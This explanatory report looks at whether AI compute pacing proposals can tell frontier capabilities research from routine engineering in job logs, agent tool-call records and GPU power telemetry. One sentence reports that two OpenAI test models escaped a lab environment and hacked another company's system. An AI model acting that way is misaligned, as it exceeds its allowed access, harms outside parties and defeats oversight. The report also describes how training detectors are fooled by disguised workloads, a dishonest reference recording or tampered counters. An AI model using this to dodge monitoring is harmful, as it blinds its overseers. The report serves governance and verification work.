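# Telling frontier capabilities research from ordinary machine learning engineering in job and tool-call records

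## What is in a job record or a tool-call record, and who would search them for signs of research?

Companies that build AI models run their work on clusters, large groups of specialized chips in a data center. Each piece of work is called a job, and the cluster's software records who submitted it, which chips it was assigned, and when it started and stopped. AI agents are language models that can act through software tools. When an agent edits a file or launches a job, it leaves a tool-call record of the action. Engineers keep both kinds of record mainly for billing and for finding out why something broke.

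In 2026 several groups proposed using the same logs to find out how much of a company's computing goes into frontier capabilities research and how much into ordinary machine learning engineering. Frontier capabilities research is work intended to improve the most capable general AI models, while ordinary machine learning engineering is building, tuning and running models for a product or service.

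### One model, from pretraining to serving

Suppose a company builds a language model called Heron. (Heron and the two records below are fictional.) The company's researchers start by training many small models to choose the data, model structure and settings. These trials show up in the job records as scattered short jobs, each on a few chips.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Its records have a large chip count, a long duration and a fairly steady power draw, plus pointers to the training code and the data set. The run also periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Chips fail during runs this long, so the team restarts from the last checkpoint and the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, opens a new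 job. One pretraining run can therefore produce a dozen job records, linked only by their names or a parent-job link.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is meant to fix that. One method is fine-tuning, further training on example answers, which appears in job records as short training jobs on modest numbers of chips. Another is reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts a task, a program scores the attempt (called a rollout), and a training step adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored well. Reinforcement learning logs therefore mix inference, which runs an already trained model to produce rollouts, with training, which adjusts the model.

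Throughout this work, the team evaluates successive checkpoints on sets of problems. These evaluations leave many short inference jobs, whose records include the name of a test set and perhaps a score. After release, Heron answers customers' requests, and the useful unit of the log changes from the job to the request, since a single serving job can run for weeks and handle millions of requests. For each request, the log records the customer's key, the model version and the number of tokens in and out. Smaller models often run alongside Heron to check the traffic for misuse.

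*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme for such logs. Companies would account for all their compute in GPU-hours (one chip used for one hour) and classify each entry as R&D, external inference for customers, internal inference for the company itself, or monitoring. An R&D entry would list its owner, chip type, time window, code and data sets, along with the agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started. An inference entry would list the key, the model, the token count and whether the output feeds into training. It would include the transcript unless the customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs. In the paper's sample log, a research entry of 96,000 GPU-hours lists a script named train.py and a mixture of web text.

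A single stage of making Heron can fall under more than one of these four types. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, reinforcement learning rollouts and the company's own coding agents as internal inference, so the post-training of one model would count partly as R&D and partly as inference.

### Two records, field by field

During Heron's post-training, an agent working for an engineer launches a fine-tuning job. The scheduler's record might look like this.

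| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 4418207 | Scheduler assigns it |
| Owner | panand | Scheduler copies it from the login |
| Project | assistant-quality | Person or agent chooses it |
| Job name | heron-ft-lr3e-5 | Person or agent types it |
| Comment | tone tuning, support chat | Person or agent types it |
| Chips | 64 H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) | Scheduler counts them |
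| Start and end | 09:14 to 15:14 | System clock |
| Energy | 380 kWh | Sensors in the servers measure it |
| Code | finetune.py, version 9c1f | Launch script points to it |
| Data | support-dialogues-v4 | Person or agent names it |
| Parent | agent session 7731 | Launching software passes it on |
| Exit status | 0 (no error) | System reports it |

Sixty-four chips running for six hours use 384 GPU-hours. An exit status of zero means only that the program finished without crashing; the tuned model could still be bad.

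The parent field leads to the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, defines an agent as a model that has access to external tools and can plan and carry out a task in a self-directed way. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* gives an example of a tool call in which a model looks up the weather in Paris. The entry contains an identifier for the call, the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and the tool's response. The entry for the call that launched job 4418207 would have the same parts and a few more.

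| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | call_0093 | Logging software assigns it |
| Session | 7731 | Logging software assigns it |
| Time | 09:13:52 | System clock |
| Tool | submit_job | Copied from the agent's call |
| Arguments | finetune.py, 64 chips, learning rate 0.00003, support-dialogues-v4 | Copied from the agent's call |
| Response | job 4418207 queued | Tool returns it |
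| Tokens | 18,400 in, 260 out | Logging software counts them |
| Stated reason | "Last run overfitted, retry with smaller steps" | Agent writes it |

(The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model.) A company can follow the standard and still keep much less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists token counts as a recommended field, but the chat history, which contains the arguments and any stated reason, is opt-in. A log with token counts and no chat history would show little more than that the agent was active at 09:13.

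### Measured fields and declared fields

The right-hand columns matter more than the middle ones. A machine measures or counts the chips, duration, energy and tokens, while a person or an agent declares the project, job name, comment and reason. Real logs have the same split. In Slurm, a widely used scheduler, a job record has a primary entry for the whole job and further entries for the steps inside it, according to its developer, SchedMD. Among the fields in the copy of the manual that Debian hosts, the submitter supplies JobName, Account and Comment, and the system fills in AllocTRES (the processors, chips and memory the job held), Elapsed, ConsumedEnergy and ExitCode. Comment comes closest to a statement of purpose, but it is free text and the submitter may leave it blank.

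Declared fields can be wrong even when nobody is being dishonest. People reuse last month's launch script and forget to change the job name, and agents write whatever label the script asks for. Some fields are partly recorded by the system and partly declared. For example, the scheduler did run a file called finetune.py, but somebody chose that name, and a reader has to open the file to learn what the code does. The same is true of data set names.

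An operator's declaration of what a GPU is doing can be checked against a physical measurement, within limits. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that a GPU drew while idle, training and running inference. He then fitted a statistical model to the current from only the declared, permitted work (idling and inference) and had it raise an alarm at anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. But the method depends on the operator being honest while the reference sample is recorded. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training and raise no alarm.

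Kimpson's monitor distinguishes two types of workload, training and inference. It doesn't identify a job's purpose, which is the main difficulty. Job 4418207, for example, might have come from a support team that wanted Heron to sound friendlier, or from a researcher testing a new fine-tuning method on whatever data was handy, who will put the method into the company's next flagship model if it works. The chips, hours, energy and exit status would be identical in both cases, and the code might be too. The records show what the cluster computed, but whether the job was research depends on why someone ran it and what came of it. What came of it may not be settled until weeks later, when a team that never touched the job uses the method.

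### Who would read the records, and why now

The immediate reason is a campaign for the ability to slow AI development. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. An early copy carried 1,171 names, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. It adds that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

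The timing helped because, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company's system.

The letter's signers did not ask for a pause, and they disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google signer, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. The signers made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a tally by Andrew Trask that used headcounts from LinkedIn and was reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the letter's request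 for tools was specific enough that people began to propose some.

Several of the proposals concern the share of compute that goes to research, and all of them need somebody to sort jobs into research and everything else. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should check the reports. He gives a 10% cap on compute for AI R&D as an example of a limit that could follow. Dean and Larsen use made-up figures to show the format, with a company's capabilities work falling from 66% of its compute to 20%. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and would press companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only after automated AI research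 had crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

Amodei's plan would also require someone to identify capabilities research, but in tool-call records instead of job records. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety than cap compute. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a much more capable new model could not help build its successors, except in safety work. Anthropic has begun to try a 14-day version on itself, which still allows security and safety research, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported. Under such a rule, if the new model edits a training script during the wait, somebody has to decide whether it was doing safety research or capabilities research.

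The people searching these records would differ widely in what they can see. A company's own staff can see everything, and in Dean and Larsen's scheme they do the first sorting, partly by hand and partly with AI classifiers, before an auditor checks it. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting access to a company's systems, would see almost everything. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of organization Amodei has in mind. Evaluators could open finetune.py or ask the engineer what she was doing.

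Cloud companies that rent out chips see less. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that these providers could probably work out a job's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used from billing and basic technical data, most of which they already hold. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to establish what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation.

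Governments checking on one another would probably start with the least information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political prospects of an international agreement can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that can be verified today or in the near future. That is encouraging for a treaty about quantities of chips, but it leaves the harder question for a treaty about research unanswered, since "allocation" can mean anything from which customer has the chips to what the customer wants them for.

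### Three terms for being wrong

Whoever reads the logs will need a test that flags suspicious jobs, because no one can read millions of records by hand. The test will make mistakes, and people who argue about it tend to misunderstand each other unless they distinguish three quantities.

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary jobs that the test wrongly flags as research. It matters to an engineer tuning a customer chatbot because it is the chance that she will have to explain her job to an auditor. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that really are research, and it matters to the auditor deciding how seriously to take a flag. The base rate is the share of all jobs that really are research. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. When research is rare, most flags can be mistakes even if the test seldom flags an ordinary job.

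The base rate of research also depends on whether one counts jobs or compute. A single pretraining run can use more GPU-hours than thousands of small experiments combined, so research might be a small share of a company's jobs and a large share of its compute, or the reverse. The rate will also differ between a frontier developer and a cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers.

Measuring any of the three requires a sample of jobs already known to be research or not. Workload type is easy to label this way, since Kimpson knew when his chip was training because he had started the training himself. Nobody has verified labels for capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen, whose scheme depends on the category, concede that it is hard to define crisply.

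## What counts as frontier capabilities research?

Work has to pass three tests to count as frontier capabilities research, and it can pass one and fail the others. It has to be research, meaning that its outcome is uncertain and somebody learns something new from it. It has to improve general capabilities, the skills a model uses across many tasks, and not only the model's performance in one product. It has to do this at the frontier, the level of the best existing models.

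Plenty of research is unrelated to general capabilities. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the handbook that governments use for research statistics, includes a hypothetical example that the Australian government wrote for companies claiming its research tax incentive. In the example, a company sells farmers a tool that helps them decide when to irrigate. It repeatedly trains a model on different mixtures of satellite images and weather data to find out which mixtures predict soil moisture. The company may register the training runs as core research because no expert could have named the right mixture in advance, but the runs would not improve a general model's abilities.

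Work can also advance the frontier without producing much new knowledge. Suppose the company behind Heron trains Heron 2 by repeating its old recipe with ten times as many chips. The engineers may be confident of the result and learn little except that the recipe still works. A tax inspector might not call that research, but anyone trying to slow the frontier would want to count it, because Heron 2 is what worries them. A graduate student with eight chips who invents a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model during training) is doing general capabilities research, but that work is far from the frontier until a large company uses the optimizer in its next flagship model.

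### What the pacing proposals would count

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also helps safety. The central cases they list are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and internal inference that supports any of these. The compute a coding agent uses to repair a data pipeline for the pretraining team would therefore count, although repairing pipelines is hardly research.

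Taken literally, "any positive effect" covers an enormous amount. Companies would publish their totals in looser categories, where non-capabilities R&D means R&D with minimal spillover into capabilities, and internal inference counts as safety work if its spillover isn't significant. A safety experiment with modest spillover could therefore be classified either way, depending on whether the classifier applies "any", "minimal" or "significant". All remaining R&D compute counts as capabilities R&D, so a doubtful job is included there unless somebody makes the case for moving it out.

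Customer inference can also count as capabilities work when its outputs feed back into training. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, the 66% of compute that goes to capabilities appears to combine 64% for capabilities R&D with 2% for this kind of inference.

Dean and Larsen admit that there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition isn't that important, so long as a company can't use compute classified as non-capabilities to greatly improve its models. This is convincing if the only aim is to stop companies from hiding research, because a broad definition that includes some harmless jobs does that well. It is less convincing for the published percentages, because if two companies classify the edge cases differently, their percentages won't be comparable and a 10% cap would restrict one more than the other.

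A treaty would need a boundary that several governments interpret the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt in progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For training, the draft sets thresholds in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

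For research, the draft treaty instead describes the kinds of work it would restrict. These are work that advances toward superintelligence and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. The treaty would use chip monitoring to check the training limits, and interviews and whistleblowers to check the research limits.

Scher, who helped write the 2025 draft, covers only research restrictions in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He names the likely targets as frontier AI research, general-purpose capabilities research and possibly AI chip design, but he leaves the exact boundary out of scope and catalogs 28 ways to verify compliance. He treats restricted research as a broader category than capabilities research. For example, a treaty might restrict methods for training a model across many scattered computers because they would help violators hide, even if they didn't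 improve any model. Under the 2025 draft, "restricted" also covers both banned research and controlled research, which is allowed under monitoring.

Some of Scher's mechanisms imply a definition based on novelty and relevance. In one, inspectors would review the code of large training runs and check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Training data is harder to classify. Better data can make a model more capable, just as a better algorithm can, but Scher expects a treaty to have trouble defining a "data improvement". He suggests simpler rules that avoid the question, such as limiting how much AI-generated data may be used, which models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover.

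### Work that is both safety and capabilities

Lifland wants companies to separate AI R&D from safety R&D in their reports, but his own organization, the AI Futures Project, doubts that a regulator could do this reliably. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Companies know much more about their experiments than a regulator does, and many cases really are ambiguous. For example, a method that makes Heron follow instructions more reliably would make it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

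The group would prefer a publication rule to deciding what counts as capabilities research. A company could claim compute as safety research only if it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. If it used that compute for capabilities work, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. When the AI Futures Project modeled such a policy, it assumed that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% used on them directly. Nobody measured that five-to-one ratio, and it matters a lot because a higher spillover would turn the safety allowance into a second budget for capabilities research.

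The same group is more hopeful about a coarser distinction, and thinks auditors could learn, with some iteration, to tell whether an AI model's activity counts as conducting or assisting AI R&D at all. A forum post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, relies on a similarly coarse distinction and proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies put into internal R&D. Enforcing the cap would not require deciding which experiments are safety work, but on its own the cap would limit safety work along with other R&D.

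Fist and colleagues instead narrow the category, and would intervene only in development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. That might exclude an experiment that made a general model slightly better at everything but include a small one that helped a model to improve itself. The reader of a log would then have to judge how dangerous a job was as well as what it was for.

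### Where the frontier is

The simplest way to locate the frontier is by the size of training runs, but any fixed size threshold becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models they describe as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly above the threshold for their proposed ban. They expect models trained with the same compute to keep getting more capable as algorithms and data improve.

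Size is also becoming a worse guide because developers now get large gains from distillation (training one model on another's outputs), synthetic data and post-training that teaches models to reason. When the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably meant a better model. Small experiments matter as well. Scher cites a 2025 estimate by Peter Barnett that developers needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An eight-chip job would fall far below any proposed threshold for frontier training.

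The alternative is to locate the frontier by what models can do. The AI Futures Project would use a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, including private benchmarks and evaluations of unreleased models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Even if he is too pessimistic, one company's job records cannot locate the frontier, because it depends on every other company's models. The records can still show whether a job used, or contributed to, that company's own best model.

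### Older rules for dividing research from routine work

Statisticians and tax authorities have separated research from routine development for decades because money depends on the distinction. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook behind most countries' research statistics, counts an activity as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

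The OECD supplement applies the five criteria for research and development to software. To be novel, the work has to add to what the industry knows, so customizing, imitating or reverse engineering software already in use does not qualify. Creativity means pursuing ideas that are not obvious. The uncertainty has to be scientific or technical; doubt about whether customers will buy the product doesn't count. Systematic work has a plan, a budget and records. Code is almost always transferable, because its owner can run it again.

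The British tax test is similar but has fewer parts. R&D takes place when a project seeks an advance in science or technology, according to ACCA's *An overview of the tax reliefs available on expenditure on research*. Under HMRC's *Chapter CIRD81900*, part of the UK tax authority's manual, there is uncertainty only if a competent professional in the field could not readily work out the answer. The newer version, HMRC's *CIRD81910*, keeps a sentence that excludes "improvements, optimisations and fine-tuning" if they do not materially affect the underlying technology. "Fine-tuning" here almost certainly has its everyday meaning of small adjustments, but the sentence would still exclude most of what machine learning engineers call fine-tuning.

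The OECD supplement also assesses each phase of a machine learning project, and counts less of the work as research than engineers might. Preparing data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project. Building and training a model is in most cases at best experimental development, the D in R&D, though some practitioners call it "research". Maintaining a deployed model almost never counts. These criteria are much narrower than Dean and Larsen's, and would exclude a lot of work that improves models by known methods.

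Work can also change status while it is under way. According to *Defining Experimental Development* (2019), experimental development is one possible stage in making a product, and it ends when the five criteria no longer apply. If a Heron engineer tries an untested fine-tuning method, her first few jobs may be research. By the fiftieth, when the team knows the method works, she is doing production engineering, even though she is running the same script on the same number of chips.

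The OECD draft warns that automating machine learning development may make its steps routine, and so call into question whether projects should still count as R&D. That makes sense for statistics, but it would be perverse to apply the same reasoning to pacing. If agents could reliably run all the experiments behind Heron 2, a statistician might stop counting those experiments as research just when the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* became most alarmed about them.

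Companies resist separating R&D from other work, even with decades of guidance. According to the OECD, Amazon refused to identify R&D separately in its financial reports, arguing in 2016 correspondence with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any dividing line would be imprecise. Yet Amazon's accounts include figures for R&D tax credits, so it evidently draws a line for that purpose. Because tax relief encourages a company to classify borderline work as research and a cap on research would encourage the opposite, an auditor could reasonably ask to see how the company classified its work for each purpose. A mismatch would prove nothing by itself, because the tests are different, but the company would have to explain it.

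### Which criteria leave a trace

Logs are good evidence that work is systematic and reproducible, for example when they show a planned series of jobs, each with a code version, a named data set and saved outputs. But these traits don't distinguish research from ordinary engineering, which is just as orderly. A model that a company retrains every day is more systematic than most research.

The OECD says that novelty, creativity and uncertainty are the criteria that need considerable thought in software, and they are also the hardest to judge from logs. Whether a method is new depends on what the rest of the industry already knows, which job records don't contain. A reviewer who reads the code can identify the method, but would still have to compare it with the published literature and with methods that rival companies keep secret to judge whether it is new.

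Uncertainty does leave some traces, such as failed runs, many variants of one setting, and tests used to choose the next run. HMRC's *CIRD81960*, British guidance on applying the tax rules to software, counts testing as R&D if its results feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that the product works, according to the OECD's summary. If parent-job links are complete, a log can show whether a test led to another training run. It is much weaker evidence of whether the test resolved a technical question or caught a typo, because an engineer hunting for a bug also runs a test, changes something and runs it again.

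The tax rules avoid this problem by relying on a different kind of record. In the Australian irrigation example, the company keeps notes on its decisions as well as its activities and spending, which later help it argue that it could not have known the answer at the outset. A cluster has no comparable record unless someone types one into a comment field.

### Six cases

The entries below are inferences from the wording of each definition, and several are open to dispute. The second column uses Dean and Larsen's definition, the third uses the draft treaty's, and the last uses the plain meaning of the term. A recommender is a model that picks what to show a user next. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as a simulated office where an agent has to file expense claims.

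| Case | Any positive capabilities effect | Draft treaty | Frascati and UK tax rules | Intended to improve the best general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel for serving customers | Yes, if it also speeds up rollouts or research agents | Unclear | Yes, if a competent professional could not readily work it out | No |
| A bank fine-tunes Heron on its own letters | Probably not, since the compute serves a customer | Probably not, for a small run | No, this is adaptation for one client | No |
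| Safety experiment on a frontier model | Yes, unless the spillover is minimal | Unclear, perhaps allowed under monitoring | Yes, if the answer is technically uncertain | No |
| Recommender retrained daily on new clicks | No | No, for a small run | No, this is routine | No |
| Replication of a rival's published training method | Yes, as an experiment to improve algorithms | Unclear, since the method is already known | Usually not, this is imitation | Yes, if the company may use it in its next flagship |
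| New reinforcement learning environment | Yes, as work on training data | Probably | Only as part of a research project | Usually yes |

The recommender is the easiest case, although "training more capable AIs", read literally, would cover a recommender that improves slightly with each daily retraining. Dean and Larsen are writing about frontier AI companies and surely mean general models. Some of those companies also run very large recommenders, so the definition has to include the word "general". Otherwise, a shopping site's daily retraining could count toward a company's capabilities total.

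The definitions disagree most about replication. The industry usually learns nothing when a lab reimplements a rival's method, so the statistical criteria exclude replication, and Scher's review for novel methods would let it pass. But the lab's own models may improve a great deal, and a company that has fallen behind can catch up this way. A rule meant to hold back the world's best models could therefore allow replication, while one meant to slow each company separately could not. The classification might also change partway through, because a replication produces new knowledge if it shows that the method fails on larger models and nobody had known that.

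A serving kernel written to save money on customer requests may also let researchers run more reinforcement learning rollouts on the chips they already have. The AI Futures Project lists continuing improvements in inference efficiency among the biggest pitfalls of even a complete pause on frontier training. Whether the kernel affects capabilities depends on who uses it next and what the company does with the chips it frees.

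Scher gives high-quality reinforcement learning environments as an example of data that advances AI capabilities, and suggests securing such data to keep it from spreading. By that reasoning, building these environments is near the center of frontier capabilities research. But most of that work is ordinary programming that needs few or no AI chips, so a cluster's job records may contain no sign of an environment until a model starts training on it.

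## What can chip measurements tell apart?

Sensors in chips and servers automatically record measurements while a job runs. In small experiments, researchers have used these records to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, with about 97 or 98% accuracy. The records don't show why someone is training the model, so a lab testing an idea for its next flagship model and a retailer teaching a chatbot its returns policy would both be labeled "training".

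### From readings to a label

The easiest readings to collect come from the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs provide them through a standard interface, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. The readings contain no code, data or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a cloud company could collect them without looking at its customers' work. The fictional Heron fine-tuning job, which ran on 64 chips for six hours, would produce about 12 million readings.

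Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features, or summary numbers, from the readings in each window. Most are simple statistics, such as average power or highest temperature. Others describe change, such as whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle, or whether memory use climbs at the start of a job and then levels off.

They then fitted a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and the answers lead to a label.

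A forest needs examples with known labels, so the researchers ran the workloads themselves and held some back for testing. Two windows from the same run look almost identical, so a forest given one as an example would probably classify the other correctly even if it had learned nothing general about training workloads. Rahman and Tajdari therefore kept all the windows of a run on the same side of the split. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, split by model, so that all the traces from Llama 3.1 8B, for example, were on the same side. This is closer to a regulator's situation, since companies will keep building models that nobody has labeled.

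### Why training leaves a trace

Running a model takes only a forward pass, in which the chip takes in text and computes an output. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip computes how changing each weight would change the error, and an optimizer update, in which it adjusts the weights accordingly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

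Heavy use of a chip is a poor test for training on its own, because some inference uses the chip just as heavily. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models without training them, and in 101 of these the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Some of the closest matches came from prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Rahman and Tajdari therefore needed features that describe change over time.

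The optimizer update is more distinctive. The current drops briefly during the update, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving weights in and out of memory, which leaves the processor with less to do. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip made training stand out more than anything else did.

Large runs leave another trace because the chips work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then they all pause to combine their results before the next step. The power draw of thousands of chips therefore rises and falls together, about once a second. A server answering customers has no such steady cycle because requests arrive at random and their mix keeps changing.

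Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle in simulated power readings for a whole data center, because they had no real facility to measure. The cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links get congested, so they used a method that follows a slowly changing frequency. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't hiding them, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large run. The meter would need only two readings a second. They designed the inference part of the simulation themselves and didn't check it against real servers.

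The size of a site's power draw is much less informative than its pattern over time. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and many sites unrelated to AI draw that much.

### How accurate the labels are

Early work studied ordinary users who had no reason to hide anything. The MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge, published in 2022, used records from a research cluster at MIT. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on the Supercloud data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, a figure it takes from a 2024 paper on cloud companies by Heim and colleagues. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Since then, researchers have published error rates,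 covered many more kinds of chip and tried sensors that the operator doesn't control.

The June study by Rahman and Tajdari is the broadest. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning (16 in one of their tables), such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. The forest labeled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and mislabeled 3.06% of the others as training.

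The paper presents this as the result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, which includes 421 runs of disguised training. The figure for undisguised work alone may therefore be somewhat better. The paper reports no errors on new undisguised runs when the forest had examples from all nine GPU models. Accuracy averaged 97.6% when one workload at a time was left out and the forest was tested on it, so the forest does slightly better on workloads it has seen before. Precision was 97.4%, but training made up about 62% of the runs, and precision would be lower on a cluster where training is rarer.

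The results also carried over to new hardware when the training examples came from varied GPUs. A random forest fitted to eight GPU models correctly classified more than 99% of undisguised windows on a ninth. One fitted to a single consumer GPU often did worse than random guessing on data center chips.

In September, Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200, another Nvidia data center chip, from the outside by clamping a probe around its power cables. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces cover inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Using 30 features, most of them describing how the signal was spread across frequencies, a pair of random forests sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97%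 accuracy on unseen models. Labeling every trace "training" would have been 55% accurate. Such fast sampling was probably unnecessary, because accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

In November, Kimpson recorded for much longer, 23.4 hours in all, but on one H200 and with a single small model. His monitor, which flags anything unlike the declared work, raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of that work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The monitor's reference recordings have to cover several days, because a reference built from about four minutes of one day's serving flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days.

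Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings, which gives the best evidence so far on how well a 97% score carries over to new recordings. The classifier fitted only to ordinary runs labeled 2.4% of his prefill windows as training. The one fitted to disguised runs as well labeled all of his prefill windows as training. Prefill, the reading of customers' prompts, is routine data center work, so a regulator using the second classifier would have flagged a company for serving its customers. The two studies used different recording settings and very different models, which may explain part of the failure, but data centers also differ from one another in these ways.

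When the researchers disguised training as other work, their classifiers still caught most of it, but missed a large share of the training hidden by a few disguises that were not among the classifiers' examples.

All of these experiments were small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and their collection doesn't include a server handling many users at once. The studies of supply current each used one GPU. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and nobody seems to have published a test of these classifiers on a real run of that size.

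The readings may not be trustworthy, because the chip's counters reach the regulator through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware that chip makers would still have to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji, Holcomb and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still be learned if neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. Timing and memory delays can still reveal patterns of use, which are useful but less specific than a label such as "training". A probe on the power cable doesn't rely on the chip or its host, but it requires letting inspectors into the building.

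### What a "training" label leaves out

If a treaty allowed a data center to serve models but not to train them, an inspector would only need to know whether training was going on. To enforce a limit on capabilities research, the inspector would also need to know what the training was for.

The classifiers' "training" label is broad. All 510 undisguised training traces that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded came from fine-tuning existing open models, which is work a retailer would do. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs include a small image classifier and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Neither collection contains a frontier experiment, but the researchers would have labeled one "training" too. The table shows what a flag means in each study and what else would cause one.

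| Detector | What a flag means | Ordinary work that gets the same flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | The chip is training a model | Fine-tuning a small language model |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, supply current | The chip is training a model | Fine-tuning an open model for a product |
| Kimpson, supply current | The work doesn't match the declaration | Any job the operator forgot to declare |
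| Kimpson and colleagues, building power | Power rises and falls in a steady cycle | Permitted fine-tuning, and possibly bulk evaluation |

Kimpson recorded a run that performed every step of training but discarded every update, so no model changed. His monitor flagged every window of the run.

A more sensitive probe wouldn't show whether a job was capabilities research or ordinary engineering. Job 4418207 would make the chips do the same forward passes, backward passes and updates whether the support team or a researcher had launched it, and their plans for the result wouldn't affect the electrical current.

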